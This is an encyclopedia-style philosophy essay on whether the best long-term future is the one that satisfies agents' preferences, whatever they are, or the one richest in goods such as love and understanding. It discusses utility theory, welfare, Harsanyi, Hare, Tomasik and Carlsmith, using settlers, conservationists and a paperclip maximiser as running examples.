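# Utopian Flourishing and the Satisfaction of Arbitrary Preferences

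## What do the preference view and the flourishing view each say?

Moral philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree about what would make it go well. On the preference view, the best future is the one that best satisfies all agents' preferences taken together, whatever those preferences are for. On the flourishing view, some ways of living and some kinds of world are good in themselves, and the best future is the one richest in them. Its supporters usually have in mind love, understanding, beauty and achievement, though their lists differ. The dispute grew out of older arguments among utilitarians about what makes a life go well. It matters more for the far future, when people might settle other star systems or design new kinds of mind.

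Suppose several agents disagree about what to do with a distant region of space that has enough matter and energy to support almost anything. Settlers want it to hold a rich civilisation, with its own music, sciences and friendships. Conservationists want it to stay a wilderness. A paperclipper, an imagined agent that wants only more paperclips, wants machines to turn it into a store of them. Philosophers use the paperclipper as the stock example of an agent whose goal looks pointless to everyone else.

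On the preference view, the best use depends on how many agents there are and how strongly each wants what it wants. If the preferences for paperclips are numerous or strong enough, making paperclips is best. On the flourishing view, the best use depends on what is worth having, and paperclips have no value in themselves. That may still leave open the choice between the other two uses, because people who hold the flourishing view can disagree about what flourishes. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard a near-ideal future would be to reach, points out that from some environmentalist perspectives settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a nature preserve. On other moral views, a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces.

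### Preferences and utility functions

An agent has a preference when they favour one state of the world over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences by two features. A preference belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that one state simply is better, and it is comparative, unlike a bare liking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that preferences in economics are total, meaning they take into account everything the agent thinks relevant. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues in reply that economists need no explicit definition of this kind. Totality is still a useful idea in ethics. For example, a settler's preference for the civilisation already takes into account her hopes for its citizens, her regret about the lost forests and her own convenience.

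A preference can be about something the agent will never experience. For example, deep ecologists may want nature left untouched even where no human is around to observe it (Tomasik 2006, *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*). Whether this preference is satisfied depends on what happens to nature, not on what they hear about it.

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that there was a fact about how much an agent prefers one thing to another. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn only the order of their preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents that order with the scores 3, 2 and 1, and also with 100, 0 and −8. In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a way to measure strength of preference using choices between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944.

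Suppose a settler ranks the civilisation first, the wilderness second and the paperclips last. We can give the civilisation a utility of 1 and the paperclips a utility of 0, though any two numbers would do if the better outcome gets the higher one. She then chooses between the wilderness for certain and a lottery that gives the civilisation with probability *p* and the paperclips otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she takes the wilderness. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.2, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so the wilderness also has a utility of 0.2 for her. A second settler with the same ranking might be indifferent only at *p* = 0.9. Their choices about lotteries show what their rankings don't, which is that the second settler values the wilderness more relative to the other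 two outcomes.

The method works only if the agent's preferences meet five conditions. She must be able to compare any two options. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. No outcome may be so good or so terrible that the slightest chance of it determines her choice between gambles, whatever else they offer. If one prize in a lottery is replaced with a prize she likes at least as much, she must like the new lottery at least as much as the old one. She must care only about the final chance of each prize, however many stages the lottery has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that when an agent's preferences meet these conditions, and only then, a utility function represents them, meaning that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique except for its unit and its zero. If *U* represents an agent's preferences,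 so does *aU* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*.

Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as hot" is true on one scale and false on the other. For the same reason, "the settler wants the civilisation five times as much as the wilderness" is meaningless. Adding 1 to all her numbers changes the ratio from 1 to 0.2 into 2 to 1.2 without changing her preferences. Gaps can still be compared, because on either scale the gap between paperclips and wilderness is a quarter of the gap between wilderness and civilisation.

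This means that if the preference view adds up utilities, the total depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the paperclipper's numbers by a million leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but when they are added to the settlers' numbers, paperclips now have the higher total. The theorem doesn't determine how one agent's scale compares with another's, so anyone who wants to add utilities needs a separate rule for putting them on one scale (a normalisation). The numbers also don't measure pleasure. According to *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical spacing of their function had any normative significance, and most advocates of expected utility agreed. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng disagrees, and Tomasik reports his argument that the function does track happiness once one allows for the limits of what people can sense.

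Some agents may have no utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Someone could easily be unable to choose between a civilisation and a wilderness in the same way. The paperclipper can rank outcomes by counting paperclips, and it meets all the conditions, because they govern how preferences fit together, not their content. A utility function is arbitrary if its content is unrestricted, so that it may favour friendship, paperclips or another's pain.

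The flourishing view can use the same mathematics. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how good a future is. They set human extinction at 0 and a best feasible future, one where things go exceptionally well, at 1. On their definition, a best feasible future is more than twice as good as an alternative exactly when a fifty-fifty gamble between that future and extinction is better than the alternative for certain. "Better" here refers to a moral ranking, which need not match anyone's wishes. A future that scores at least 0.9 is a near-best future, or eutopia.

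### Welfare and happiness machines

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* ties the notion to the words "good for" and explains them with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. If a world containing only this painting has any value, that value is not anyone's welfare. Welfarists, who think that welfare is the only value, will say that such a world is worth nothing. Supporters of the flourishing view can agree or disagree. One might protect a wilderness for the sake of the animals in it, and another for a beauty that nobody will ever see.

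Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually divided theories of welfare into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* is among the works that criticize this division, but the division remains standard.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists, also called desire theorists, hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better and that their value does not reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person whatever experiences she thought most enjoyable, shows how the theories differ. A woman on the machine who believes she is writing a great novel has the pleasure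 of writing one, but she has not written the novel she wanted to write and has achieved nothing.

Theories of the good life can differ over why things are good for people as well as over which things are. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that the best life is full of enjoyable experiences, but the hedonist would say these are good because they are pleasant, while the desire theorist would say they are good because people want them. Some objective list theorists are perfectionists, who explain the items on the list by the development of valuable human capacities. Others think that friendship, for example, is good for people and that this needs no deeper explanation. Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, instead takes a creature's good to be a favourable fit between its nature and the world, so what is good for sharks may not be good for ants. On hybrid theories, knowledge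 or friendship benefits only a person who enjoys it or wants it. This answers the complaint that objective lists include things as good for people regardless of what those people themselves enjoy or want.

In ordinary life it seldom matters which theory is right. Tomasik guesses that his selfish preferences and his happiness agree about 90 per cent of the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons why the theories agree so well at present. We usually help people by giving them money, education or health, which are useful for nearly everything, and the objective goods that people say they want also tend to improve their experiences. But this agreement depends on our psychology and circumstances. A very advanced civilisation could design minds for which satisfied preferences, good experiences and objective goods no longer go together.

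Their example is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. That future could be superb if hedonism is true, but on an objective list theory it may lack almost everything of value. The opposite mistake is also possible. If later generations build a civilisation of striving, discovery and deep friendship, and conscious experience turns out to be all that matters, they will have used vast resources on novels and laboratories when those resources could have supported bliss. For a preference-satisfaction theorist, the value of the machines' lives depends on what the machines want. If they want only to go on as they are, they have everything they want, but if they want nothing, bliss alone does them no good. Designers could also make beings who get all they want and feel very little.

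Hedonism is therefore hard to place in the debate between the preference view and the flourishing view. Like the flourishing view, it holds that some things are good whether or not anybody prefers them, but pleasure is the only item on its list. A hedonist will side with the settlers against the paperclipper, but may not side with them against the happiness machines.

### What an agent wants and what is good for it

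A botanist close to death hopes that a rare orchid will survive on an island she has never visited. The orchid survives after her death. Her preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that her life went better as a result. An agent's preferences rank whole states of the world, and most of what those states contain has nothing to do with the agent, while its welfare concerns its own life. Rankings by preference and by welfare always agree only for an agent that cares about nothing but itself. Both rankings are written as a number for each agent in each outcome, which makes it easy to mistake "she prefers it" for "it is better for her".

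The two rankings also need different kinds of support. An agent's wants are facts about its psychology that one can in principle learn by observing and asking, while what is good for it is a question of value that requires some theory of welfare. The gap is widest for the paperclipper. A store of paperclips in the distant region gives it exactly what it wants, even if it never hears of them. Yet it may feel nothing, and it may care about its own survival only as a way to make more paperclips. A benefactor who set aside its wants and asked what would be good for it might find no answer.

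People who try to help others face the same gap. Tomasik mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. A benefactor who cares about the monk's comfort has a reason to bring him dinner, but one who cares about what he wants has a reason to leave him alone. Better information may not remove this conflict. The monk might know everything about hunger and still choose to fast, in which case his idealised preference, meaning what he would want if fully informed and after careful reflection, is the one he already has.

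Some philosophers define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, share the belief that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", and admit that some now regard it as unsound and old-fashioned. If every preference counts towards welfare, the orchid's survival did improve the botanist's life. Few people accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and those who base welfare on preferences usually count only some of them. The preference view does not need this claim, however, because one can hold that it matters whether agents get what they want even when getting it does not benefit them. This version gives full weight to the paperclipper's wish without implying that paperclips benefit the paperclipper.

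### What is good, and how goods combine

Arguments about the two views often conflate two questions. The first is whether the good consists of the things agents want or of things that are excellent even if nobody wants them. The second is about aggregation, which is how to combine many goods or many agents' preferences into one verdict on a whole future. A person can answer these questions separately, so accepting the preference view doesn't commit them to adding up preferences, though it is natural to picture the view as a sum.

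Suppose four agents have a say over the region: two paperclippers, a settler and a conservationist. Each values an outcome by the share of the region put to its favoured use, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. If they fail to agree, they will fight and ruin the region, which each counts as 0. Assume for the moment that these scales are comparable. If we add utilities, every acre given to paperclips satisfies two agents and every other acre satisfies one, so the whole region should go to paperclips, for a total of 2. The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that instead maximises the product of the agents' gains, measured from the point where talks fail. That rule gives half the region to paperclips and a quarter each to the civilisation and the wilderness. The total drops to 1.5, but every agent gets some of what it wants. Both procedures belong to the preference view, because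 neither depends on whether paperclips are worth having.

The flourishing view allows the same variety. On the additive versions that Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear, each parcel of resources contributes value regardless of what happens elsewhere. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Other versions multiply scores for different goods. For example, a future whose citizens are all clones might score 0.9 out of 1 on happiness and 0.9 on freedom, but only 0.1 on diversity. Multiplying these scores gives 0.081, whereas averaging them gives 0.63.

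Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy model of this kind, in which a future's value is the product of five random factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. The model shows how a single serious flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future if value behaved this way. It does not establish that value does, because the independence of the factors and their multiplication are both assumptions.

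Keeping the two choices separate helps show what an objection is aimed at. Someone who thinks it wrong for two paperclippers to take the whole region from the settler and the conservationist may be objecting to adding up preferences, and can still think that paperclippers' preferences count. Similarly, a critic who rejects the idea that a galaxy of flourishing people is negligible is objecting to linear value, and can still believe that flourishing is good whether or not anyone wants it.

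### Three meanings of "justified"

A settler who calls her utopia justified might mean that a future with the civilisation is *better* than one with the wilderness or the paperclips. She might mean that she *may work for it*, by settling her share of the region, persuading the others, or buying them out. Or she might mean that she *may bring it about against the others' will*, for example by clearing the forest despite the conservationist's protests or melting down the paperclipper's paperclips.

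Ranking one future above another does not by itself justify acting to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a moral view can assign a value to every outcome, and satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, without implying that we should always choose the best one. Act-utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Most other people need a further premise about rights, consent or authority to accept that someone may force an outcome on others because it is excellent. Working for an ideal peacefully needs much less justification, and we commonly accept it from people whose ideals we think mistaken.

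The same separation applies within a single life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can consistently hold a highly élitist theory of welfare and accept a strict liberal ban on interfering with anyone for their own good, and that on some readings John Stuart Mill came close to doing so. Someone who holds the flourishing view can therefore be certain that the civilisation is better and still refuse to touch a tree without the conservationist's consent.

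The preference view also doesn't guarantee that people will be left alone. Tomasik is drawn to it partly because it respects individual autonomy, but he says it differs from libertarianism because it may require a person to act against her own wishes to satisfy the wishes of others. In the example of the four agents, adding utilities overrode the conservationist's wishes in this way, since it gave her forest to the paperclippers and counted her objection as only one number in the total.

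## Why satisfy preferences whatever they are for?

The American philosopher William James thought that anyone who refuses to satisfy a creature's demand must explain why. He asked of any demand, however slight, "Ought it not, for its own sole sake, to be satisfied?" In his view, the only possible proof that it ought not would be another creature who demanded the opposite. Fehige and Wessels print the passage at the front of *Preferences*, next to an opposing one from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls wrote that, in matters of justice, having a compelling desire no more shows that it should be satisfied than holding a conviction strongly shows that it is true.

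On James's principle, the paperclipper's wish counts until somebody objects, and then the two wishes must be weighed against each other. Later defenders of the preference view have offered arguments for the principle.

### Preference autonomy

In a 1977 essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), the economist John Harsanyi set out a principle he called preference autonomy. According to this principle, an individual's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that individual.

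Harsanyi defended this view mainly by criticizing the alternatives. Hedonists assume that people are after pleasure, but someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and someone working on a problem may care more about solving it than about the satisfaction of having solved it. Harsanyi saw no reason to build an assumption about what people want into a moral theory. The philosopher G. E. Moore measured utility by "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those involved in friendship, science and the appreciation of art. People want other things as well, and Harsanyi did not see how anyone could prove that they should want only these.

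This demand for proof also applies to Harsanyi's own principle. He conceded at the end of the essay that rational argument can establish only conditional instructions, such as "if you want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve, do this". So a person who cares about beauty and does not want such an observer's approval has made no error of reasoning.

Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true, or idealised, preferences. For example, if a settler wants to build on a flood plain because she has misread the map, building there is not her true preference. Harsanyi counted only true preferences, and he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism and malice.

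Ng (1999) argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that if we discount preferences that rest on ignorance, as Harsanyi does, we should also discount those that come from inborn irrational tendencies, such as caring too little about our future welfare. He thinks this leads to happiness as the standard. But Harsanyi can reply that the two corrections differ. Telling the settler about the flood plain helps her get what she already wants. If she knows all the facts and still cares little about her old age, calling her irrational requires a standard that she may not share.

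Preference autonomy is a claim about what is good for one individual, while the preference view is a claim about whole futures. Deriving the second from the first requires a premise of impartiality, that a preference counts equally whoever has it, and a premise that only preferences make a future better or worse. Harsanyi accepted both premises. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, his ethical individualism makes moral evaluation depend only on the evaluations of individuals and leaves no place for what he called "impersonal cultural values". A supporter of the flourishing view can accept preference autonomy and impartiality but reject the second premise. She can say that each settler's good consists in getting what that settler wants, and that great music also makes a future better, apart from anyone's preferences.

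### Hare and Singer on changing places

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive the missing premises from the meaning of moral words. He sketched the argument in a 1976 paper, also in Sen and Williams's collection, and developed it in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

Suppose a settler wants to clear a valley that a conservationist wants to preserve. According to Hare, moral judgements are prescriptions, so if the settler judges that she ought to clear the valley, she is prescribing that action. She is also prescribing it universally, for every situation exactly like this one, whichever part she plays in it. So she must be willing to have the valley cleared in an imaginary case where she is the conservationist and has his desires instead of her own.

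To decide whether she is willing, she imagines being in each affected person's position in turn. In the conservationist's position she would have his desires, so she would want the valley to stay as it is. In her own position she wants it cleared. Since she might be any of these people, she gives every position equal weight and chooses whatever best satisfies all their desires taken together. Like Harsanyi, Hare counts idealised desires.

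At this point the content of preferences stops mattering. The settler may object that she thinks a civilisation is worth having and doesn't merely want one. Hare replies that an ideal is a kind of desire. In his view, she must put her ideal aside while making the moral decision and count it as one desire among those of the people affected. He wrote that it "makes no difference who has the ideal", and accepted that this would hold even for a fanatic with terrible desires, provided they were strong enough.

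Peter Singer gave a shorter and more cautious version in *Practical Ethics* (1979). A person deciding what to do naturally begins with her own interests. To think ethically, she must accept that they do not count for more just because they are hers, so she has to weigh everyone's interests alike. Singer presented the resulting utilitarianism as a minimal position and argued that anyone who wants to add rights or ideals has to give a reason.

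Critics found a gap in Hare's version, which Rabinowicz (2009) calls the No-Conflict Problem in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*. After imagining herself in the conservationist's position, the settler prefers that the valley be cleared in the actual case and left alone in the case where she is the conservationist. These preferences don't conflict, because they concern different situations and could both be satisfied. Universalising requires her to give the same verdict in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the stronger preference should determine that verdict. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair in 1996, but Rabinowicz found in the 2009 paper that it led to other difficulties.

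Even Hare's allies doubted that he had derived so much from language. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agreed with J. L. Mackie that analyzing what words mean can't compel anyone to become a utilitarian, though Singer thought Hare could use some of Mackie's own arguments to fill the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to accept the theory as logically valid.

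Hare's step about ideals seems to be the weakest one for the dispute about flourishing. A settler who believes that music is worth having thinks she is right about something, and that she would be wrong if music were worthless. If Hare counts her belief as a desire, he assumes that there is nothing for her to be right about. That may be true, but the two sides disagree about it, so a supporter of the flourishing view has no reason to grant it at the start.

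Singer later gave up the preference view. Tomasik reports an interview in which Singer said he was closer to the hedonism of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, because he thought only consciously experienced events matter. He wanted to understand experience more broadly than as raw pleasure and pain. On this view, the survival of the botanist's orchid after her death does nothing for her, since she never experiences it. He and a co-author replied to critics of his new position in Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*.

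Perry, in *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism*, attributes Singer's rethinking to Sidgwick and to Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, and describes Singer as increasingly open to the idea that ethics has an objective basis. In an interview, Walker's *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer grouped Parfit with Kant and Sidgwick, who believed in objective reasons for action, and contrasted them with David Hume and philosophers in his tradition, such as Mackie. This disagreement bears on the earlier argument because it is natural to build ethics out of wants if all our reasons come from what we want, but if we can have reasons that don't depend on wants, somebody has to explain why wants should be the measure of a good future.

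### Chris and Dorothy

Tomasik moved in the other direction, from hedonism towards the preference view, and his argument for it does not rely on Hare's theory of language. He first imagines a universe of stars and lifeless planets, where he thinks nothing matters because nobody exists to care about anything. He then adds a single being, Chris, who believes his one ethical obligation is to build domino towers. Because no other ethical principle exists in this universe, he argues, there is "some quasi-universal sense" in which it is ethical for Chris to stack dominoes.

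Now Dorothy appears, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. Neither she nor Chris can do what they think is right without violating the other's principle. If Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his, Tomasik says, then in a sense it "exists" twice as much. The quasi-universal view therefore gives her belief twice as much consideration, and on that view it is best that the towers are not built. Tomasik gets preference utilitarianism by applying this reasoning to any finite number of beings whose convictions have finite strength. The beings do not have to be able to state what they want. In a universe containing only a mouse in pain, Tomasik counts the mouse's implicit wish even though it never thinks "I wish this would stop".

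Even if he is right about the empty universe, and ethics needs someone to whom things can matter, it doesn't follow that whatever this being cares about is good. A supporter of the flourishing view can say that once Chris exists, there are better and worse ways for him to live, and that spending eternity on dominoes is one of the worse ones.

Dorothy and Chris each have one belief, and the greater intensity of Dorothy's is a fact about her psychology. Moving from "twice as strong" to "counts twice" also requires the premise, which Tomasik does not state, that a preference's moral weight is proportional to its strength. Rawls's remark about convictions is an objection to this premise. If Chris and Dorothy disagreed about arithmetic, nobody would settle the sum by asking which of them was more certain. Tomasik might answer that facts can settle disagreements about arithmetic but not about domino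 towers. But then the argument depends on there being no facts about value, which his story did not establish. "Twice as strong" also assumes a common scale for comparing strength between two minds, which a utility function doesn't provide.

Sen and Williams separate two ideas that the story conflates. The first is that a thing has value only if somebody desires it. The second is that it has value to the extent that people desire it. The empty universe supports at most the first idea. They admit that holding the first without the second is awkward, because something could then be highly valuable while one person wanted it very slightly, and worthless as soon as that person lost interest.

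Even if Dorothy's preference deserves twice the weight, it is not obvious that she should get everything. Chris and Dorothy could divide the universe so that two thirds of it stays free of towers, or they could draw lots with odds of two to one in her favour. Both schemes give her twice the consideration he gets. Tomasik's verdict depends on the further assumption that we should maximise total preference satisfaction.

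### The Golden Rule

Tomasik puts more trust in a simpler argument. He wants his preferences to be satisfied, and he doesn't always want to be made happier. An agent who tried to make him as happy as possible would erase his concern about suffering and fill him with drugs. He would hate this, so it seems wrong to do the equivalent to anyone else. He applies this Golden Rule even to aliens whose overriding goal is to compute the digits of pi, because, he says, we would care about the digits too if we were those aliens. Harsanyi also appealed to the Golden Rule. Heath (1988) quotes him as saying that only a theory that judges outcomes by people's own attitudes and wants can do full justice to it.

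Tomasik later called this argument "slightly circular". The rule is to treat others as we would *have* them treat us, that is, as we prefer, so preferences are built into it. A hedonist could replace it with "improve others' hedonic well-being". Tomasik still favours the usual version because it is simpler and respects what others want, whatever that is.

The Golden Rule is also ambiguous. Suppose a grandmother is choosing a present for Billy, who wants an Xbox, but she thinks a guide to wildflowers would be better for him. She will buy the guide if she asks what she would want in his place with her own values, and the Xbox only if she asks what she would want with *his* values, as Hare's method requires. People who cite the Golden Rule to support the preference view need the second reading, but the rule's wording doesn't establish which reading is right. A person might even want others to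 give her what is really good for her when she is mistaken about what that is, and the Golden Rule would then require her to do the same for them.

### Does helping people mean imposing on them?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the grandmother's case, thinks that part of the Golden Rule argument survives these doubts. He separates the theory that a person's welfare is the satisfaction of all her idealised preferences, including those about distant things, from all other theories of welfare: hedonism, objective list theories, and theories that count only a person's preferences about her own life. He argues that a helper who accepts any of these other theories will predictably do things that the people she helps, even after careful reflection, wish she hadn't.

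Suppose a friend wants to do something for Carlsmith's sake. She can send him on a luxury cruise or give humanity a 5 per cent better chance of one day creating a utopia, which he will never see. He asks her to help bring about the utopia. If she judges by what is good *for him*, she may buy the cruise anyway, and he says that would make him very angry.

In his second case, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. A helper can give each of them five units of pleasure, or give nine units to Sally and none to Bob. A hedonist chooses five each, since a total of ten is more than nine. But Sally and Bob both prefer the other option, and would still prefer it after reflection. So a hedonist helper, acting out of concern for them both, brings about an outcome that only the helper prefers.

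David Sobel had made a similar complaint in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*. He argues that each person is due some weight in moral deliberation, but if a theory counts only her welfare, she has no say in which of her concerns receive that weight. Under Sobel's autonomy principle, the informed agent chooses which concerns receive it, so Bob could give his weight to Sally's pleasure.

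In both cases, as with the fasting monk, promoting someone's welfare differs from respecting her aims. It is less clear that we should always follow her aims. The first case is more persuasive because Carlsmith asks for a utopia, which most readers would also like to see. If the paperclipper turned down a repair to its own body and asked instead for a 5 per cent higher chance that a distant galaxy becomes paperclips, fewer people would feel that a kind helper must agree. In the second case, Ng would object that the preference view counts Sally's pleasure twice, once because it is good for Sally and again because Bob cares about it. He would count any happiness Bob gets from seeing Sally pleased, but not Bob's concern for her in itself. By that method, the helper was right to give five each.

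Carlsmith thinks his charge is more serious if there are no mind-independent facts about value. A realist, who believes there are such facts, may be paternalistic if she gives Bob pleasure against his wishes. But if pleasure really is what is good for Bob, she can say that she is following the facts and not just her own taste. A subjectivist, who thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own idealised preferences, can't say this, because she had to decide for herself what to treat as good for people. Carlsmith compares her to a Johnny Appleseed who gives everyone apple trees, including farmers who would rather have cherries, because apple trees are what he likes to give.

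Carlsmith nevertheless sides with Appleseed. He feels some sympathy for odd preferences and would happily make a few paperclips for a robot that lay awake hoping for them. But suppose distant star systems contain so many paperclip maximisers that building paperclip factories would best satisfy preferences overall. He would have to give up saving lives and helping to create a beautiful future, and the maximisers would never learn what he did. He isn't willing to do it. He would feel hostage to whatever utility functions happened to exist, and if a machine kept producing agents with random goals, his life's work would amount to randomising the universe. He has the same reaction to the preferences of sadists and to the claims of possible people who will never exist.

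So he accepts that helping others involves some imposition, as the lesser of two evils, but he has a mild kind in mind. He wouldn't give people things they do not want, and he thinks we should lean strongly towards buying Billy the Xbox. He would offer the goods he believes in, and if some agents didn't want them, he would turn to others who do. The grandmother with the wildflower guide imposes on Billy in this weak sense. She takes nothing from him, and Billy is free to leave the book on the shelf, which is very different from clearing a conservationist's forest over his protests.

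### Neutrality, equal weights and power

Subjectivism, the view that no preference is objectively better than any other, doesn't require us to be neutral between the settlers and the paperclipper. If there are no objective values, then "treat all preferences alike" isn't one either. A settler who promotes music because she loves it isn't making a factual mistake, and neither is an observer who refuses to take sides. Subjectivism means we can't justify favouring the settlers by saying the paperclipper is objectively wrong, but it doesn't justify neutrality. Someone who wants to be neutral needs a value such as respect or kindness. Tomasik seems to agree, since he describes his motive as "being nice" and denies that it rests on moral realism.

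Equal weighting is therefore a value that some people hold and others don't. Chris wants towers and Dorothy wants none, and neither wants a fair-minded third party to add up their wishes. Some writers support equal weights by asking us to choose as if we had an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi's essay contains a version of this argument. Tomasik likes its egalitarian spirit but thinks it begs the question, because nothing in the thought experiment explains why the chances should be equal. They could just as well depend on brain size or power.

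When only one person is affected, the preference view imposes very little, because the helper does what that person wants. Carlsmith's complaint is strongest in this case. When people's wishes conflict, as they will over the long-term future, somebody has to lose under any rule, as the conservationist did when the two paperclippers outweighed him. A defender of the preference view can still say that his wishes were given some weight before they were overridden, whereas a planner who looks only at flourishing might have given them none.

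A different defence of neutrality appeals to reciprocity. We respect the paperclipper's wishes, and in return it respects ours. Both sides gain from trade and peace, and Tomasik notes that altruism tends to evolve where agents deal with each other repeatedly. But reciprocity only gives us a reason to respect those who can repay or harm us. As Tomasik says, bargaining leaves out animals and future generations, except to the extent that somebody powerful cares about them. It also gives us no reason to make paperclips for maximisers in star systems we will never deal with. Carlsmith thinks cooperation has an important role where values diverge sharply, but doubts that it can replace moral concern, because of what it implies for the powerless. The preference view is supposed to count everyone's wishes, so it can't rest on reciprocity alone.

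In practice, acting on either view may often lead to the same future. Carlsmith points out that a great many people want others to save lives and build flourishing civilisations, so someone who does these things also satisfies many people's preferences. If most agents would like a world rich in love, discovery and beauty, satisfying their preferences may itself mean building a utopia. In the cruise example, a helper who followed Carlsmith's preferences would already work for the utopia, while one who cared only about his enjoyment would buy him the ticket.

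On the preference view, however, the reason to create that utopia is that people want it, and most of those people want it because they think it is worth having. A settler may or may not see her wish for music as evidence that music is valuable, but she is unlikely to think that her wish makes it valuable. If her descendants stopped caring about music and wanted paperclips instead, she would probably say that they had lost something, whereas on the preference view the best future would have changed along with their wants.

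## Whose preferences count, and how are they compared?

To satisfy all preferences taken together, we first have to decide which things have preferences. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 22.5 degrees and off when the room is warm enough, so we might loosely say that it wants the room to be at 22.5 degrees. If that counts as a preference, then on the preference view, opening a window in winter is slightly bad even in an empty house, because it frustrates the thermostat's preference.

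Tomasik takes seriously the possibility that thermostats have preferences. People and animals also sense their surroundings and act to keep their bodies in a steady state, so he thinks we can see them as very complicated thermostats. He might give a thermostat's preference a tiny weight, and would sooner thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. But if a thermostat counts a little, a chemical bond between two atoms may too, and there are so many more bonds than mice that the bonds could together outweigh them. Tomasik replies that a digital thermostat contains a small computer, which makes it far more complex than a bond, and that complexity may add weight. Whether bonds still outweigh mice depends on how fast the weight falls as systems get simpler, which the preference view does not specify.

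Firms also behave as if they had goals, and economists often use the same equations for a firm's output as for a consumer's utility. If a firm's goals count, its employees seem to count twice, once as people and again as parts of the firm. Tomasik feels he doesn't care about firms apart from the people in them, though he isn't sure this feeling would survive reflection. He is more inclined to care about his pi-computing aliens, even if they aren't conscious. He suspects this is because he can imagine being the alien more easily than being the firm. Even if he's right, this doesn't show that the alien's goal matters more.

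Deciding whose preferences count can settle a practical dispute before anyone compares how strong those preferences are. Tomasik thinks that wild animals suffer so much that there should probably be less wilderness, and conservationists disagree. If only the humans count, the two sides might compromise. If every animal that a predator will eat alive also counts, the animals' preferences far outweigh those of the conservationists. Tomasik expects the conservationists to complain that he has picked a method that favours his side. They might even reply that nature itself prefers to be left alone, and that this preference is strong enough to outweigh those of all the animals.

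### Does a preference need a conscious mind?

Tomasik considers two tests for whether a thing's preferences matter. One is consciousness, meaning having experiences. The other is agency, meaning choosing actions to bring about a goal. He finds it plausible that passing either test is enough, but he worries that he values agency for the wrong reason, which is that we have to bargain with agents.

A friend told Tomasik that something that feels nothing is no more valuable than a rock. Tomasik answered that what such an agent wants is valuable to the agent, even if it isn't valuable to his friend. The friend could fairly reply that nothing is valuable *to* a rock, and that an agent without experiences may be like a rock in this respect.

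Carlsmith would make a few paperclips for a robot that lay awake hoping for them. To test this sympathy, he imagined a mobile factory that runs sophisticated software and turns everything it owns into paperclips, but has no experiences. His sympathy faded quickly, but he couldn't see what justified the change. If preferences are what matter, it's odd to ignore some of them because their owner lacks some other feature. He suspected that he was favouring whatever happened to trigger his sympathy. But counting the preferences of every goal-directed system didn't appeal to him either. If attributing a preference to something is just a convenient way to predict its behaviour, then viruses, economies and forest fires may have preferences too.

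A supporter of the preference view could say that consciousness isn't an extra requirement, because favouring one state of the world over another already takes a point of view, and only a conscious being has one. This excludes thermostats without adding a new value to the theory. But on the preference view, the dying botanist's wish for her orchid is satisfied if the orchid survives, even though she feels nothing when it does. If it doesn't matter whether anyone experiences the satisfaction of a wish, supporters of the view need to explain why it matters whether the one who has the wish can experience anything. They can't give the hedonist's explanation, which is that only experiences matter.

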